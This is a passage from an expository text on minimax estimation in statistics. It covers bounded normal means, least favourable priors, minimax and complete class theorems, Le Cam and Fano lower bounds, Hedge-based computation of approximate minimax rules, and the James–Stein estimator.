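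At m = 1 the rule is tanh(x). Its risk is about 0.45 at the ends of the interval and 0.39 in the middle, so the minimax risk is 0.45. If we ignored the interval and reported X, the risk would be 1, so Dou and van Eeden (2009), in *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean*, put the gain from using the restriction at 55%.

A simpler rule achieves much of that gain. A linear rule estimates θ as cX for some constant c, and its risk is c² + (1 − c)²θ², which is highest at θ = ±m. The worst-case risk is smallest when c = m²/(1 + m²), and it then also equals m²/(1 + m²). At m = 1, the estimate is X/2 and the worst-case risk is 0.5, about 11% above the minimax risk. The two rules can give quite different estimates, though. An observation of 1 gives 0.76 under the minimax rule and 0.5 under the linear one, while an observation of 3 gives 0.995 and 1.5.

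If we know that θ is at most 1, an estimate of 1.5 must be wrong, and moving it back to 1 brings it closer to every possible θ. The best linear rule is therefore inadmissible, and *A note on the bounded normal mean problem* shows that truncating it this way gives a better approximation to the minimax risk. But truncating a poor rule doesn't necessarily make it a good one. Dou and van Eeden found that when m is below about 0.52, always reporting 0 beats the truncated version of X at every θ in the interval.

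The table compares the minimax risk with the risk of the best linear rule. The minimax risk follows from the gains that Dou and van Eeden report.

| m | Least favourable points | Minimax risk | Best linear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −m, m | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | −m, m | 0.374 | 0.390 |
| 1.0 | −m, m | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | −m, 0, m | 0.576 | 0.692 |

The two-point prior fails badly once the interval is much wider. At m = 2 the risk of m·tanh(mx) is about 0.27 at the ends but about 2.5 at θ = 0, because the rule treats almost every observation as evidence for one end or the other. Reporting X without using the restriction at all would be better. Nature can exploit the rule by moving some weight to the middle, which is what the three-point prior does. With probability α on 0 and the rest split between −m and m, the Bayes rule becomes

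δ(x) = (1 − α)m·tanh(mx)/(1 − α + α·e^(m²/2)/cosh(mx)).

The extra term in the denominator pulls the estimate towards 0, most strongly when x is small. One then adjusts α until the risk at 0 equals the risk at the ends. Casella and Strawderman's sufficient conditions for this rule to be minimax hold for m between 1.4 and 1.6.

There is no formula for general m, but the form of the solution is known. *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (Montiel Olea and Zubova, 2026) cites results that the least favourable prior is unique and puts its weight on finitely many points, and that the minimax rule has the same risk at all of them. The number of points is finite because the risk of a rule confined to [−m, m] is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. If the risk reached its maximum at infinitely many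 points of the interval, it would be constant for every θ on the line, but it grows without limit as θ moves away from the interval. The paper also gives the known result that, for every m, the best linear rule's worst-case risk is at most 25% above the minimax risk.

### When no single prior will do

As the interval widens, Nature needs more points. *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (Barletta and Dytso, 2026) proves that the number of points grows at least as fast as a constant times m√(log m), and that each point has probability at most a constant divided by m. The minimax risk rises towards 1, falling short by about π²/m² for large m. This suggests that with no restriction on θ, the minimax risk is 1 and a least favourable prior would have to be spread evenly over the whole line. No probability distribution can be spread this way, because a positive constant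 density would have infinite total mass.

A sequence of ever flatter priors does the job instead. Take n independent normal observations with known variance σ², and write v = σ²/n for the variance of the sample mean. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayes rule multiplies the sample mean by τ²/(τ² + v), and its average risk is

B(π) = vτ²/(τ² + v).

With v = 1, this lower bound is 0.5 for τ = 1, 0.9 for τ = 3 and 0.99 for τ = 10. As τ grows, the bound approaches v, so no rule can have a worst-case risk below v. The sample mean has risk v at every θ and is therefore minimax. This argument also proves the lower bound that the last section used when the variance was unknown.

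Under the general version of the test, a rule is minimax if its worst-case risk is no higher than the limit of B(π) along some sequence of priors, which statisticians call a least favourable sequence. When the test uses a single prior with a unique Bayes rule, every other rule is strictly worse on average under that prior, so the minimax rule is unique. With a sequence, this strict inequality can become an equality in the limit, so the test does not rule out other minimax rules, some of which may be better.

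For a single observation, the minimax risk on the half-line θ ≥ c from the last section is again 1. The half-line contains intervals of every length, and a larger parameter space cannot have a lower minimax risk.

Flat priors work for other problems with the same kind of symmetry. *On Predictive Density Estimation for Location Families* (2014) uses normal priors of growing variance to show that a standard forecast of a future observation's distribution is minimax when the loss is the integrated squared difference between the forecast and true densities. Some problems combine a flat prior with a bounded one. *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) estimates a quantity θ from data that may include a bias b. The least favourable prior is flat for θ, because the problem is the same whatever the value of θ, while the prior for the scaled bias has to be found by numerical optimisation.

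### When the best lower bound equals the minimax risk

In every example so far, Nature's best lower bound matched the statistician's best upper bound. The minimax theorem gives a condition under which they must. In the form stated by Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis*, it says that if the parameter space is finite and the statistician may use lotteries, then

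sup over π of B(π) = V,

and a least favourable prior exists.

With two parameter values, we can prove this by drawing the risk set, which is convex because the statistician may use lotteries. No rule has both risks below V, so the risk set does not overlap the region where both coordinates are below V. That region is also convex, so a straight line separates the two. The line's equation has the form w₁R(θ₁, δ) + w₂R(θ₂, δ) = constant. Neither weight can be negative, because the region extends indefinitely down and to the left, so we can scale the weights to add up to 1 and treat them as a prior. The line passes through the corner (V, V) and every rule lies on or above it, so every rule has an average risk of at least V under this prior. For the commuter, the line runs through transit and car, with weights of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for sun. The same argument works for any finite number of parameter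 values, with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the line.

Without lotteries, the risk set need not be convex, and the theorem can fail. If the commuter must choose one of the four actions, the minimax loss is 5, but no prior gives a lower bound above 3.8.

If the parameter space is infinite, the theorem can fail even with lotteries. Duanmu and colleagues give an example from a textbook by the statistician Thomas Ferguson in which both players choose a number from 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. There are no data. The statistician loses 1 if Nature's number is smaller, wins 1 if it is larger, and breaks even if they are equal. Whatever lottery the statistician uses, finitely many numbers account for all but a tiny part of its probability. Nature can choose a number smaller than all of these and win with probability close to 1, so the minimax value is 1. Similarly, whatever prior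 Nature uses, the statistician can choose a number that is smaller than Nature's with probability close to 1, so B(π) = −1 for every prior. Every prior is technically least favourable, since all have the same B(π), but none can be used to find the minimax value.

The gap can even be infinite. Duanmu and colleagues also consider guessing a real number θ when the loss is the distance between the guess and θ if that distance is rational, and 0 otherwise. The statistician may use lotteries over a countable set of guesses. Any such lottery gives positive probability to some guess, and θ can be at an arbitrarily large rational distance from that guess, so the worst-case risk is infinite. The real numbers can be divided into uncountably many classes, with two numbers in the same class if they differ by a rational number. A prior can give positive probability to only countably many of these classes,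 so a statistician who knows the prior can guess a number from a class with probability zero and have an average loss of 0.

The failure in the game of smaller numbers occurs because Nature cannot choose 0, the limit of the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. If we let Nature choose 0 and leave the statistician's options unchanged, a prior with all its weight on 0 gives every rule a loss of 1, and the two values agree.

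By a general theorem that covers this repair, the two values agree and a least favourable prior exists if the minimax risk is finite, the parameter space is compact, and every rule's risk function is upper semicontinuous, meaning that the risk at a point is never below the limiting values of the risk as θ approaches that point. Both the coin and the bounded normal mean satisfy these conditions. Their parameter spaces are closed intervals, and their risk functions are continuous if we confine estimates to the parameter space, which never increases the risk under squared error. If the parameter space is totally bounded, meaning that finitely many balls of any given size can cover it, it is enough that a single constant limits how steeply any rule's risk can change with θ. Then there is a least favourable sequence of priors, each on finitely many points.

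These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The unrestricted normal mean has a parameter space that is not compact, but its two values are equal, as we showed with the flat priors. We also do not need a minimax theorem to use the test. If a rule and a prior, or a sequence of priors, give matching bounds, the easy inequality alone proves that the rule is minimax. The theorem is useful before we have found matching bounds, because we can use it to learn when a search for them can succeed.

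One can also keep the parameter space unchanged and allow Nature more priors. Ordinary probability is countably additive, meaning that the probability of a countable collection of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. If we require this only for finite collections, a prior can give probability zero to each of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and probability one to the whole set. David Heath and William Sudderth proved in 1972 that the two values agree if Nature may use such priors and every risk function is bounded.

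Duanmu and colleagues go further with nonstandard analysis, which makes rigorous use of infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. They prove that if priors may assign infinitesimal probabilities, the two values agree in every statistical decision problem, with no conditions on the parameter space or the risk functions. When the minimax risk is finite, every minimax rule is also Bayes for one of these priors, up to an infinitesimal difference in average risk. In the game of smaller numbers, Nature can put all its weight on 1/K, where K is an infinitely large whole number, and the statistician then loses 1 whatever the lottery. This makes the two values equal but doesn't help the statistician choose a rule, because every rule in that game has a worst-case risk of 1 and is therefore minimax.

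## Bounding or computing the minimax risk when there is no formula

The exact solutions so far needed a prior whose Bayes rule and average risk we could compute, which few problems allow. Kandasamy's lecture slides *Lower Bounds* mention estimating a regression function when we know only a bound on its slope. A prior would then be a distribution over functions, and its Bayes rule would be hard to derive.

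We can still bound the minimax risk V from above and below. As before, any rule's worst-case risk is an upper bound on V, and if we can't compute that risk exactly, an upper bound on it is enough. For a lower bound, we restrict the parameter space to a few values that are hard to distinguish using the data. This restriction can't increase the minimax risk, so any lower bound for the restricted problem is also a lower bound on V.

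### Two values that are hard to tell apart

The simplest version, due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, keeps only two values, θ₀ and θ₁. Let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of the data under each. The *total variation distance* TV between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. The overlap, the integral of min(p₀, p₁), equals 1 − TV.

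Suppose that no action is good for both values, so that L(θ₀, a) + L(θ₁, a) ≥ Δ for every action a. If each value has prior probability 1/2, the average risk of a rule δ is

½ ∫ [L(θ₀, δ(x))p₀(x) + L(θ₁, δ(x))p₁(x)] dx.

Losses here are never negative, so replacing both densities with the smaller of the two at each x can only lower the integral. The two losses then add up to at least Δ, and what remains is the overlap. Since an average risk under any prior bounds V from below,

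V ≥ (Δ/2)(1 − TV).

This is the form in Han (2021), in *Le Cam's two-point method*. A more common version turns estimation into a test. Take n normal observations with variance 1 and two possible means 2t/√n apart. After estimating the mean, guess whichever of the two is nearer. If the guess is wrong, the estimate has missed by at least t/√n, so the risk is at least t²/n times the probability of a wrong guess. According to CMU's lecture notes, the best test errs with average probability ½(1 − TV). For these two normal distributions that is Φ(−t), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so

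V ≥ t²Φ(−t)/n.

As t grows, wrong guesses become rarer but each one causes a larger loss. The bound is highest at t ≈ 1.19, where the means are about 2.4 standard errors apart and the best test fails 12% of the time. At that point the bound is 0.166/n, while the exact minimax risk is 1/n.

Some of this sixfold gap comes from the algebra. The testing version counts no loss when the guess is right, although an estimate halfway between the means misses both. Han's form counts this loss and doubles the bound to about 0.33/n. It is still loose because it uses only the smaller of the two densities at each point. With means two standard errors apart, it gives 0.317/n, while the exact average risk for that two-point prior is the 0.45/n we found for the bounded normal mean. The rest of the gap arises because the statistician knows that only two values are possible.

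This method gives a poor constant, but it requires only an upper bound on TV, not a Bayes rule. The usual way to get that bound is through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p₀/p₁) when θ₀ is true. For n independent observations, the KL divergence is n times the divergence for one, and Kandasamy shows that 1 − TV is at least ½e^(−KL). In the normal problem, using this inequality reduces the lower bound on the risk to 0.092/n, which still falls as 1/n.

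A lower bound can also reveal that a familiar rule is poor. Suppose the observations are uniform between 0 and θ, with θ between 1 and 2. Twice the sample mean is right on average and has risk θ²/(3n). But any observation above 1 rules out θ = 1, so the values 1 and 1 + t are hard to tell apart only if t is about 1/n or less. The two-point bound in IISc's *Le Cam's method* is therefore 1/(27n²), far below the risk of the doubled mean. The gap is due to the rule rather than the bound, because the largest observation has risk 2θ²/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which also shrinks in proportion to 1/n² for large n. For 100 observations and θ = 1, this risk is 0.00019, against 0.0033 for the doubled mean.

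### More than two values

When θ is a list of d normal means and the loss is the sum of the squared errors, the exact minimax risk is d/n. But the best two-point bound is the same as for a single mean, because the overlap of two normal distributions depends only on the distance between their centres. With a hundred means, the minimax risk is about three hundred times the bound.

Fano's inequality, from information theory, allows N values. Let θ be equally likely to be any of them, and let I be the mutual information between θ and the data, which measures in logarithmic units how much the data reduce our uncertainty about θ. Every test then picks a wrong value with probability at least

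1 − (I + log 2)/log N.

Identifying one value out of N takes log N units of information, and processing the data cannot produce more than the I units they contain. Kandasamy also shows that I is at most the average KL divergence between pairs of values. Packing more values into the same region therefore raises log N without raising the limit on I. In d dimensions, a ball whose radius is twice the spacing can hold at least 2^d points, so log N grows in proportion to d. The squared spacing can therefore be proportional to d/n while the error probability stays above one half, which gives a lower bound proportional to d/n once d is more than a few.

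Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, study a statistician who forecasts each observation from the earlier ones and whose loss is the KL divergence of the forecast from the truth. For this loss, mutual information is the average risk itself, and the minimax total risk is the largest mutual information that any prior can produce.

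The standard example of a minimax rate is a smooth function. Suppose we want the height of an unknown density at the point 1/2, and the density has smoothness s (for s = 2, this means roughly a limit on its second derivative). Han compares a flat density with one that has a small bump at 1/2, offset by dips so that the total probability stays 1. If the bump has width h, smoothness limits its height to a multiple of h^s. The KL divergence is proportional to n times the squared height times the width, or nh^(2s+1), so it stays bounded if h = n^(−1/(2s+1)). We then can't reliably tell whether the bump is there, and the worst-case absolute error is at least a constant times

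n^(−s/(2s+1)).

For s = 2 this is n^(−2/5), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many observations, compared with four times for a mean.

A two-point bound is enough for estimating a regression function's height at one point, but according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, it is not enough for estimating the whole function under integrated squared error. With normal noise, the KL divergence between two regression functions is proportional to n times their integrated squared difference. If two functions are hard to tell apart, their integrated squared difference is therefore at most a multiple of 1/n, so no two-point bound can exceed that order.

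The remedy is to line up about 1/h bumps side by side, each of which may be present or absent. The data leave every one of them in doubt, and each wrong decision costs about h^(2s+1), which is 1/n for the h above. Adding up the bumps gives a lower bound proportional to h^(2s), or

n^(−2s/(2s+1)).

Assouad's lemma adds up these yes-or-no errors, and is one of the inequalities that *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives. Fano's inequality gives the same rate if we keep only patterns that differ in many bumps. For the upper bound, a suitably weighted average of the observations within h of each point has squared bias of order h^(2s) and variance of order 1/(nh). These are of the same order at the h used in the lower bound, so the two bounds have the same rate.

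### What a matching rate establishes

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) gives the usual definition of rate optimality for regret, which carries over to risk. A rule is rate-optimal if, for some sequence a_n and positive constants c and C, its worst-case risk is at most Ca_n and no rule's worst-case risk is below ca_n. No other rule can then have a worst-case risk that shrinks faster, so there is no need to search for one. The rate also shows how the required sample size grows with the desired precision.

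The minimax rate is little help in choosing among rate-optimal rules. Discarding nine-tenths of a normal sample and averaging the rest gives a risk of 10/n, which is rate-optimal. The sample proportion is rate-optimal for the coin, as Kandasamy notes, but it is not minimax. For planning a study, the constants can matter more than the rate, since a lower bound of 0.166/n and an upper bound of 1/n leave a sixfold range for the required sample size.

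A minimax rate also does not describe the risk at any particular θ. In the density problem, the difficult bump gets narrower as n grows, so the worst-case density changes with the sample size. The error for any fixed density may fall faster than the minimax rate.

Bounds are sometimes enough to rank two rules when their exact worst-case risks are unknown. As Opocher points out, if a lower bound on one rule's worst-case risk is above an upper bound on the other's, the minimax criterion prefers the other rule.

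### The worst case near a single parameter value

Joseph Hodges found an example in 1951 that shows the problem with comparing rules by the limits of their risks as n grows with θ fixed. One might make this comparison if the worst case over the whole parameter space is too pessimistic. For n normal observations with variance 1, Hodges's estimator reports the sample mean if its absolute value is at least n^(−1/4), and 0 otherwise. The table gives n times the estimator's risk. For the sample mean, this value is always 1.

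| n | θ = 0 | θ = n^(−1/4) | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 50.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 500.5 | 1.0 |

For any fixed θ other than zero, the cut-off eventually falls far below θ and Hodges's estimator behaves like the sample mean. At zero it does far better, which is why statisticians call it superefficient. But at every sample size there are values of θ near the cut-off where the estimator equals 0 about half the time and has a much higher risk than the sample mean. These values don't affect the limit at any fixed θ, because they move towards zero as n grows. Lecture notes from Seoul National University (2018) list the exclusion of such estimators as a reason for using minimax risk.

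Jaroslav Hájek and Le Cam found a compromise between a fixed θ and the whole parameter space. Their local asymptotic minimax theorem takes the worst case over a neighbourhood of a chosen θ₀ that shrinks as n grows. In a smooth model with one parameter, every sequence of estimators T_n satisfies

lim (c → ∞) lim inf (n → ∞) sup over |θ − θ₀| ≤ c/√n of n·E_θ(T_n − θ)² ≥ 1/I(θ₀).

Here I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the distribution of one observation is to θ. It is 1 for the normal mean and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the coin. The neighbourhood has a half-width of c/√n because differences of that size remain hard to detect however large the sample is.

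At this scale, a smooth model behaves like a single normal observation with variance 1/I(θ₀) and an unknown mean. When I(θ₀) = 1, the problem in this neighbourhood becomes estimating a normal mean between −c and c. As we saw earlier, the minimax risk for that problem rises towards 1 as the interval widens. Hodges's estimator does badly here because it almost always equals 0 near zero, so n times its risk is about nθ², which reaches c² at the edge of the neighbourhood.

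The local worst case can also favour a different rule from the global one. For the coin, the local bound at p = 0.1 is 0.09, and the sample proportion attains it. For the exact minimax rule, n times the risk tends to 0.25 at every p, so the rule is locally asymptotically minimax only at p = 1/2. Its risk at p = 0.1 stays higher than necessary because it guards against a fair coin even when the sample is large enough to rule one out. For large samples, the local criterion seems to me more sensible in this problem.

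The theorem gives no bound on how large n must be. Han shows why this matters using the example of estimating the entropy of a distribution over k categories under squared error. For fixed k and large n, the local theorem gives a risk of order (log k)²/n. The full minimax rate has another term, (k/(n log n))², which the local limit misses. Ignoring constants, with a million categories and 100,000 observations, the local term is about 0.002 and the missing term is about 0.75. The theorem also assumes that the model is correct and smooth, and the uniform example is not smooth. A later section drops the assumption that the model is correct.

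### Computing an approximate minimax rule

If we are content with numbers for one particular problem, we can ask a computer to play the game against Nature. A rule is *ε-minimax* if its worst-case risk is within ε of the smallest attainable. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, give a procedure that finds such a rule among all lotteries over a finite list of I rules. Computer scientists know it as the Hedge algorithm, and it is a form of mirror descent, a general method for minimising convex functions. It requires a number M that no listed rule's risk exceeds at any θ. The steps are:

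1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to get a lottery over the rules.
3. Find the parameter value θ_t at which this lottery has the highest risk.
4. Multiply the weight of each rule d_i by exp(−ηR(θ_t, d_i)), where η = ε/M², so that rules with a high risk at θ_t lose the most weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds, rounded up, and report the average of all the lotteries, not the last one.

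In the commuter example without the option of staying home, M = 8, and we take ε = 0.1. The first lottery gives car, bike and transit a third each. Its expected loss is 5.33 in rain and 2.33 in sun, so Nature picks rain and the bike loses the most weight. After enough rounds in which rain is worse, the lottery puts so much weight on the car that sun becomes the worse case, and the weights start to move back. After 14,063 rounds, the average lottery has a worst-case loss of at most 3.9, compared with the exact minimax risk of 3.8.

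The reason for averaging is also the core of the proof. The worst-case risk of the average lottery is at most the average of the worst-case risks in the separate rounds. By a standard property of these weights, that average exceeds what any fixed lottery would have lost against the same sequence θ₁, θ₂, … by at most

ln(I)/(Tη) + ηM²/2

after T rounds. The first term is the cost of learning slowly and the second is the cost of overreacting to each round. The chosen η and T make each at most ε/2. The minimax lottery would have lost at most V on average against the same sequence, where V is now the minimax risk for the list, so the worst-case risk of the reported lottery is at most V + ε.

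The frequencies of Nature's choices θ₁, θ₂, … also form a prior that is least favourable to within ε. For the commuter, between 57% and 65% of the rounds must therefore have been rainy, close to the exact 60%. The prior gives a lower bound on V and the lottery gives an upper bound, so we can stop as soon as the bounds are close enough.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of rules on the list, so squaring the number of rules only doubles the number of rounds. Halving ε quadruples it. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that, apart from the factor ln(I), no deterministic method that uses only the worst-case risk and its slopes can do better in general, unless ε is very small.

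They tried the procedure on three econometric problems, two of which have known solutions. In one, a policymaker has a trial estimate with a standard error of 1, but the policy's effect in the target population may differ from its effect in the trial population by up to 3. The loss is regret, and the minimax value is 1.5. The list contained 501 rules that adopt the policy if the estimate exceeds some threshold. With ε = 0.15, the computation took 9,974 rounds and about four minutes, and the resulting lottery had a worst-case regret of 1.50016. The upper and lower bounds were already within 0.15 of each other after two rounds. The second problem fixed a prior for the effect in the trial population and took the worst case over the rest. The result was 1.45838, and the exact value is 1.45833.

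The third problem had no known answer. Researchers had tested training in mobile banking for families of migrant workers in Bangladesh, and the problem was to choose which of three migration routes to use for such an experiment so that its result would be most useful elsewhere. When the result was to guide policy on one other route, the procedure gave Dhaka–Pabna, the candidate most similar to that route, a probability of 0.94. With 38 other routes to consider, the probability fell to about 0.6.

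### Where computation still fails

Most of the difficulty is in step 3, because finding the worst θ is itself an optimisation problem and the risk can have many local peaks. If the search falls short of the true maximum by at most some fixed amount in every round, the guarantee weakens by only that amount. In the Bangladesh problem, however, the software could not certify how close it had come to the maximum, so the answer is ε-minimax only if the search succeeded. The method also needs a finite M, so the parameter space must be restricted whenever a listed rule's risk would otherwise be unbounded.

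Reporting the Bayes rule for an approximately least favourable prior is also unsafe, although economists have often done it, because the rule's worst-case risk can be well above the minimax value. In the trial problem, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues found a prior whose average risk, 1.451, was well within ε of the minimax value. Its Bayes rule adopts the policy whenever the estimate is positive, and has a worst-case regret of 1.744. Under the exact least favourable prior, every rule is a Bayes rule, so the prior can't be used to choose between them. A lottery that gives each round's Bayes rule an equal chance of being used does guarantee a worst-case regret within ε of the minimax value.

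The number of dimensions limits these methods most. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, use a rival method, fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the other's past choices. They too search for Nature's reply on a grid, and they call this search the main computational hurdle. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues compared the two methods on a choice between three treatments with five patients each. With 101 grid points per treatment, or about a million in all, both methods finished within ten minutes. Fictitious play bounded the minimax regret between 0.083 and 0.084, and Hedge bounded it between 0.069 and 0.084.

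With 1,001 points per treatment, the grid has a billion points, and 20 rounds of Hedge took 28 minutes and 17 gigabytes of memory. A version that recomputes the weights instead of storing them cut this to 16 minutes and under one gigabyte. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε = 0.1 requires 4,146 rounds, or about 55 hours at the faster speed, and 0.1 is larger than the minimax regret. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take a hundred times as long. In practice, the bounds computed during the run are much more informative than the advance guarantee, but each round still requires searching the grid.

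A coarser grid saves time but can distort the result. Hamze Bajgiran and colleagues explain why the distortion is worst when the data are precise. After an observation, only parameter values close to those that fit it should keep much probability. If the grid has few points there, the Bayes rule picks the nearest one, and its risk is a poor guide to the original problem.

Neural networks can represent both players without a grid, and researchers have trained them against each other. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues caution that such training may settle at a point where neither player gains from a small change, and that the resulting rule may not be close to minimax.

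## Checking a minimax rule against its rivals

A minimax rule has the lowest worst-case risk, but a user also cares about its risk at parameter values other than the worst. We can find most of its faults by comparing its whole risk function with that of a simple alternative.

### The rest of the risk curve

The minimax estimate of a coin's bias has risk 1/(4(1 + √n)²) at every p, while the sample proportion has risk p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for p shows that the minimax rule has the lower risk only when p differs from 1/2 by less than

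√(1 + 2√n)/(2(1 + √n)).

For 100 tosses, this half-width is 0.208. The sample proportion is therefore better whenever p is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71, which is 58% of the parameter space. For large n, the half-width is close to 0.71/n^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many tosses.

| Tosses | Minimax rule wins for p between | Its risk at p = 0.5, relative to X/n | Its risk at p = 0.1, relative to X/n |
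|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 and 0.83 | 42% lower | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 0.29 and 0.71 | 17% lower | 2.3 times |
| 1,000 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 6% lower | 2.6 times |
| 10,000 | 0.43 and 0.57 | 2% lower | 2.7 times |

As n grows, the minimax rule has lower risk than the sample proportion over a smaller range of p and by a smaller margin, while at p = 0.1 the ratio of its risk to the sample proportion's rises towards 2.8. The minimax rule is a reasonable choice with few tosses. Under a uniform prior, its average risk is lower than the sample proportion's for up to 19 tosses and higher beyond that.

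With many tosses, the minimax rule seems hard to justify unless we expect p to be near 1/2. A pollster in a close two-party race might expect that, but an engineer estimating a failure rate would not. We can draw the two risk curves without a prior, but we need at least a rough idea of p to choose between the rules.

### Rules that another rule beats

If one rule's risk is at least as low as another's at every parameter value and lower at some, the first rule *dominates* the second. A rule is admissible if no rule dominates it.

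A unique minimax rule is admissible, because any rule that dominated it would have a worst-case risk at least as low and so would also be minimax. As Manski and Tetenov point out, a minimax rule that ties with another may do needlessly badly at parameter values that don't determine the maximum. For the commuter without a car, transit is minimax, with losses of 5 in rain and 2 in sun. An old bus with losses of 5 in rain and 4 in sun is also minimax, but transit dominates it.

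Admissibility is a weak test, because failing it is a good reason to drop a rule but passing it is only a slight recommendation. The coin's minimax rule is admissible because it is the only minimax rule. The sample proportion is also admissible. When we divide squared error by p(1 − p), it is the only Bayes rule for a uniform prior, so no rule dominates it under that loss, and this reweighting of the loss does not affect admissibility. Even the rule that always reports 1/2 is admissible, because no other rule matches its zero risk at p = 1/2.

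### The complete class theorem

A set of rules is a *complete class* if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. Anyone who accepts dominance can then ignore the rules outside. By Wald's complete class theorem, the Bayes rules form a complete class if the parameter space is finite, losses are never negative, the statistician may use lotteries, and the risk set includes its lower boundary, so that some rule attains each point on that boundary. Every admissible rule is then Bayes for some prior.

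The proof uses a separating line, as the proof of the minimax theorem does, but here the line passes through the admissible rule's point in the risk set. The line's weights form a prior under which no rule has a lower average risk than the admissible rule.

A Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every parameter value positive weight, but may be inadmissible otherwise. For example, if a commuter without a car is certain of rain, the old bus ties with transit, so it is a Bayes rule even though it is inadmissible.

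If the parameter space is infinite, the theorem needs either more conditions, such as compactness of that space and continuous risk functions, or a wider notion of prior. For example, the sample mean of normal data is admissible for a single unknown mean, but it is Bayes only in the limit of increasingly flat priors. Duanmu and colleagues cite versions of the theorem that avoid such conditions by allowing priors that have infinitesimal probabilities or are only finitely additive.

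Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether the theorem supports Bayesianism, but it does not determine which prior to use. It shows only that a given rule has a matching prior. With the car available again, the bike is a Bayes choice for the commuter if the probability of rain is at most 0.4, transit if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the car if it is at least 0.6. A commuter who takes transit could hold any prior in the middle range, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer that range to the others.

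The matching prior can also be absurd. Under plain squared error, the sample proportion is Bayes only for priors that put all their weight on p = 0 and p = 1. If the first toss lands heads, such a prior implies that all the others will too, so a record with both heads and tails has probability zero and any response to it is Bayes. Nobody who uses the sample proportion believes this about coins. Because the same rule is Bayes for a uniform prior under the weighted loss, we can't infer a user's beliefs from the rule without knowing the loss.

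### Three or more normal means

The best-known inadmissible minimax rule is a natural estimator of several normal means. Suppose we have one observation X_i for each of d unknown means θ_i, with independent normal errors of variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors of the d estimates. The ordinary estimator estimates each θ_i by X_i. Its risk is d at every θ, and it is minimax by the same flat-prior argument as for a single mean.

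Charles Stein showed in 1956 that the ordinary estimate is inadmissible when d is at least 3. In 1961, Stein and Willard James gave an explicit rule that dominates it. With S standing for the sum of the squared observations, their estimate of θ_i is

(1 − (d − 2)/S)X_i.

Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, explain where the formula comes from. If the means were draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayes rule would multiply each observation by 1 − 1/(1 + τ²). We do not know τ², but S/(1 + τ²) has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, so its reciprocal averages 1/(d − 2). This makes (d − 2)/S an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²), and the James–Stein rule uses it in place of the unknown value.

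The rule's advantage does not depend on the means being random. Write the estimate as X_i − g_i, with g_i = (d − 2)X_i/S. Expanding the squared errors gives a risk of

d − 2E[Σ(X_i − θ_i)g_i] + E[Σg_i²].

For normal data, integration by parts turns E[(X_i − θ_i)g_i] into the expected derivative of g_i with respect to X_i. These derivatives add up to (d − 2)²/S, and so do the squares g_i². The risk is therefore

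R(θ, δ) = d − (d − 2)²E[1/S].

Since 1/S is positive, this is below d for every θ. When all the means are zero, E[1/S] = 1/(d − 2) and the risk is 2, however many means there are. The table gives the risk for ten means that are all the same distance from zero.

| Distance of each mean from zero | Ordinary estimate | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 |

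The James–Stein risk approaches 10 as the means move away from zero, so its supremum equals that of the ordinary estimate and both rules are minimax. The worst-case criterion ranks them equally, although James–Stein has lower risk at every θ. A minimax rule therefore need not be unique or admissible, and a user who accepted the first one found in this example could have five times the necessary risk.

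The gain is large only if the means are close to the point we shrink towards, which need not be zero. Koenker and Gu describe a version that shrinks towards the average of the observations and uses d − 3 in place of d − 2. The average is usually a better guess than zero when the quantities are of the same kind.

The improvement is in the total risk, and the expected squared error for a single mean can rise. Suppose nine of the ten means are zero and the tenth is 3.16. The total risk is again 6.2, since it depends only on the sum of the squared means. But the expected squared error for the tenth mean rises from 1 to about 2.9, while for each of the others it falls to about 0.37. If the ten means are the effects of ten hospitals, the estimate becomes less accurate for the exceptional hospital and more accurate for the rest. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the sum of squared errors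 is the right loss.

### A second look at James–Stein

Risk is mean loss, so a rule with lower risk can still be more likely to produce a very large loss. Manski and Tetenov therefore compared the full loss distributions of the James–Stein rule and the ordinary estimate for three means, using 100 million simulated draws with all three means at zero. For most of the range, the James–Stein rule was less likely to exceed a given loss, but it was more likely to exceed losses above about 12, so it does not stochastically dominate the ordinary estimate.

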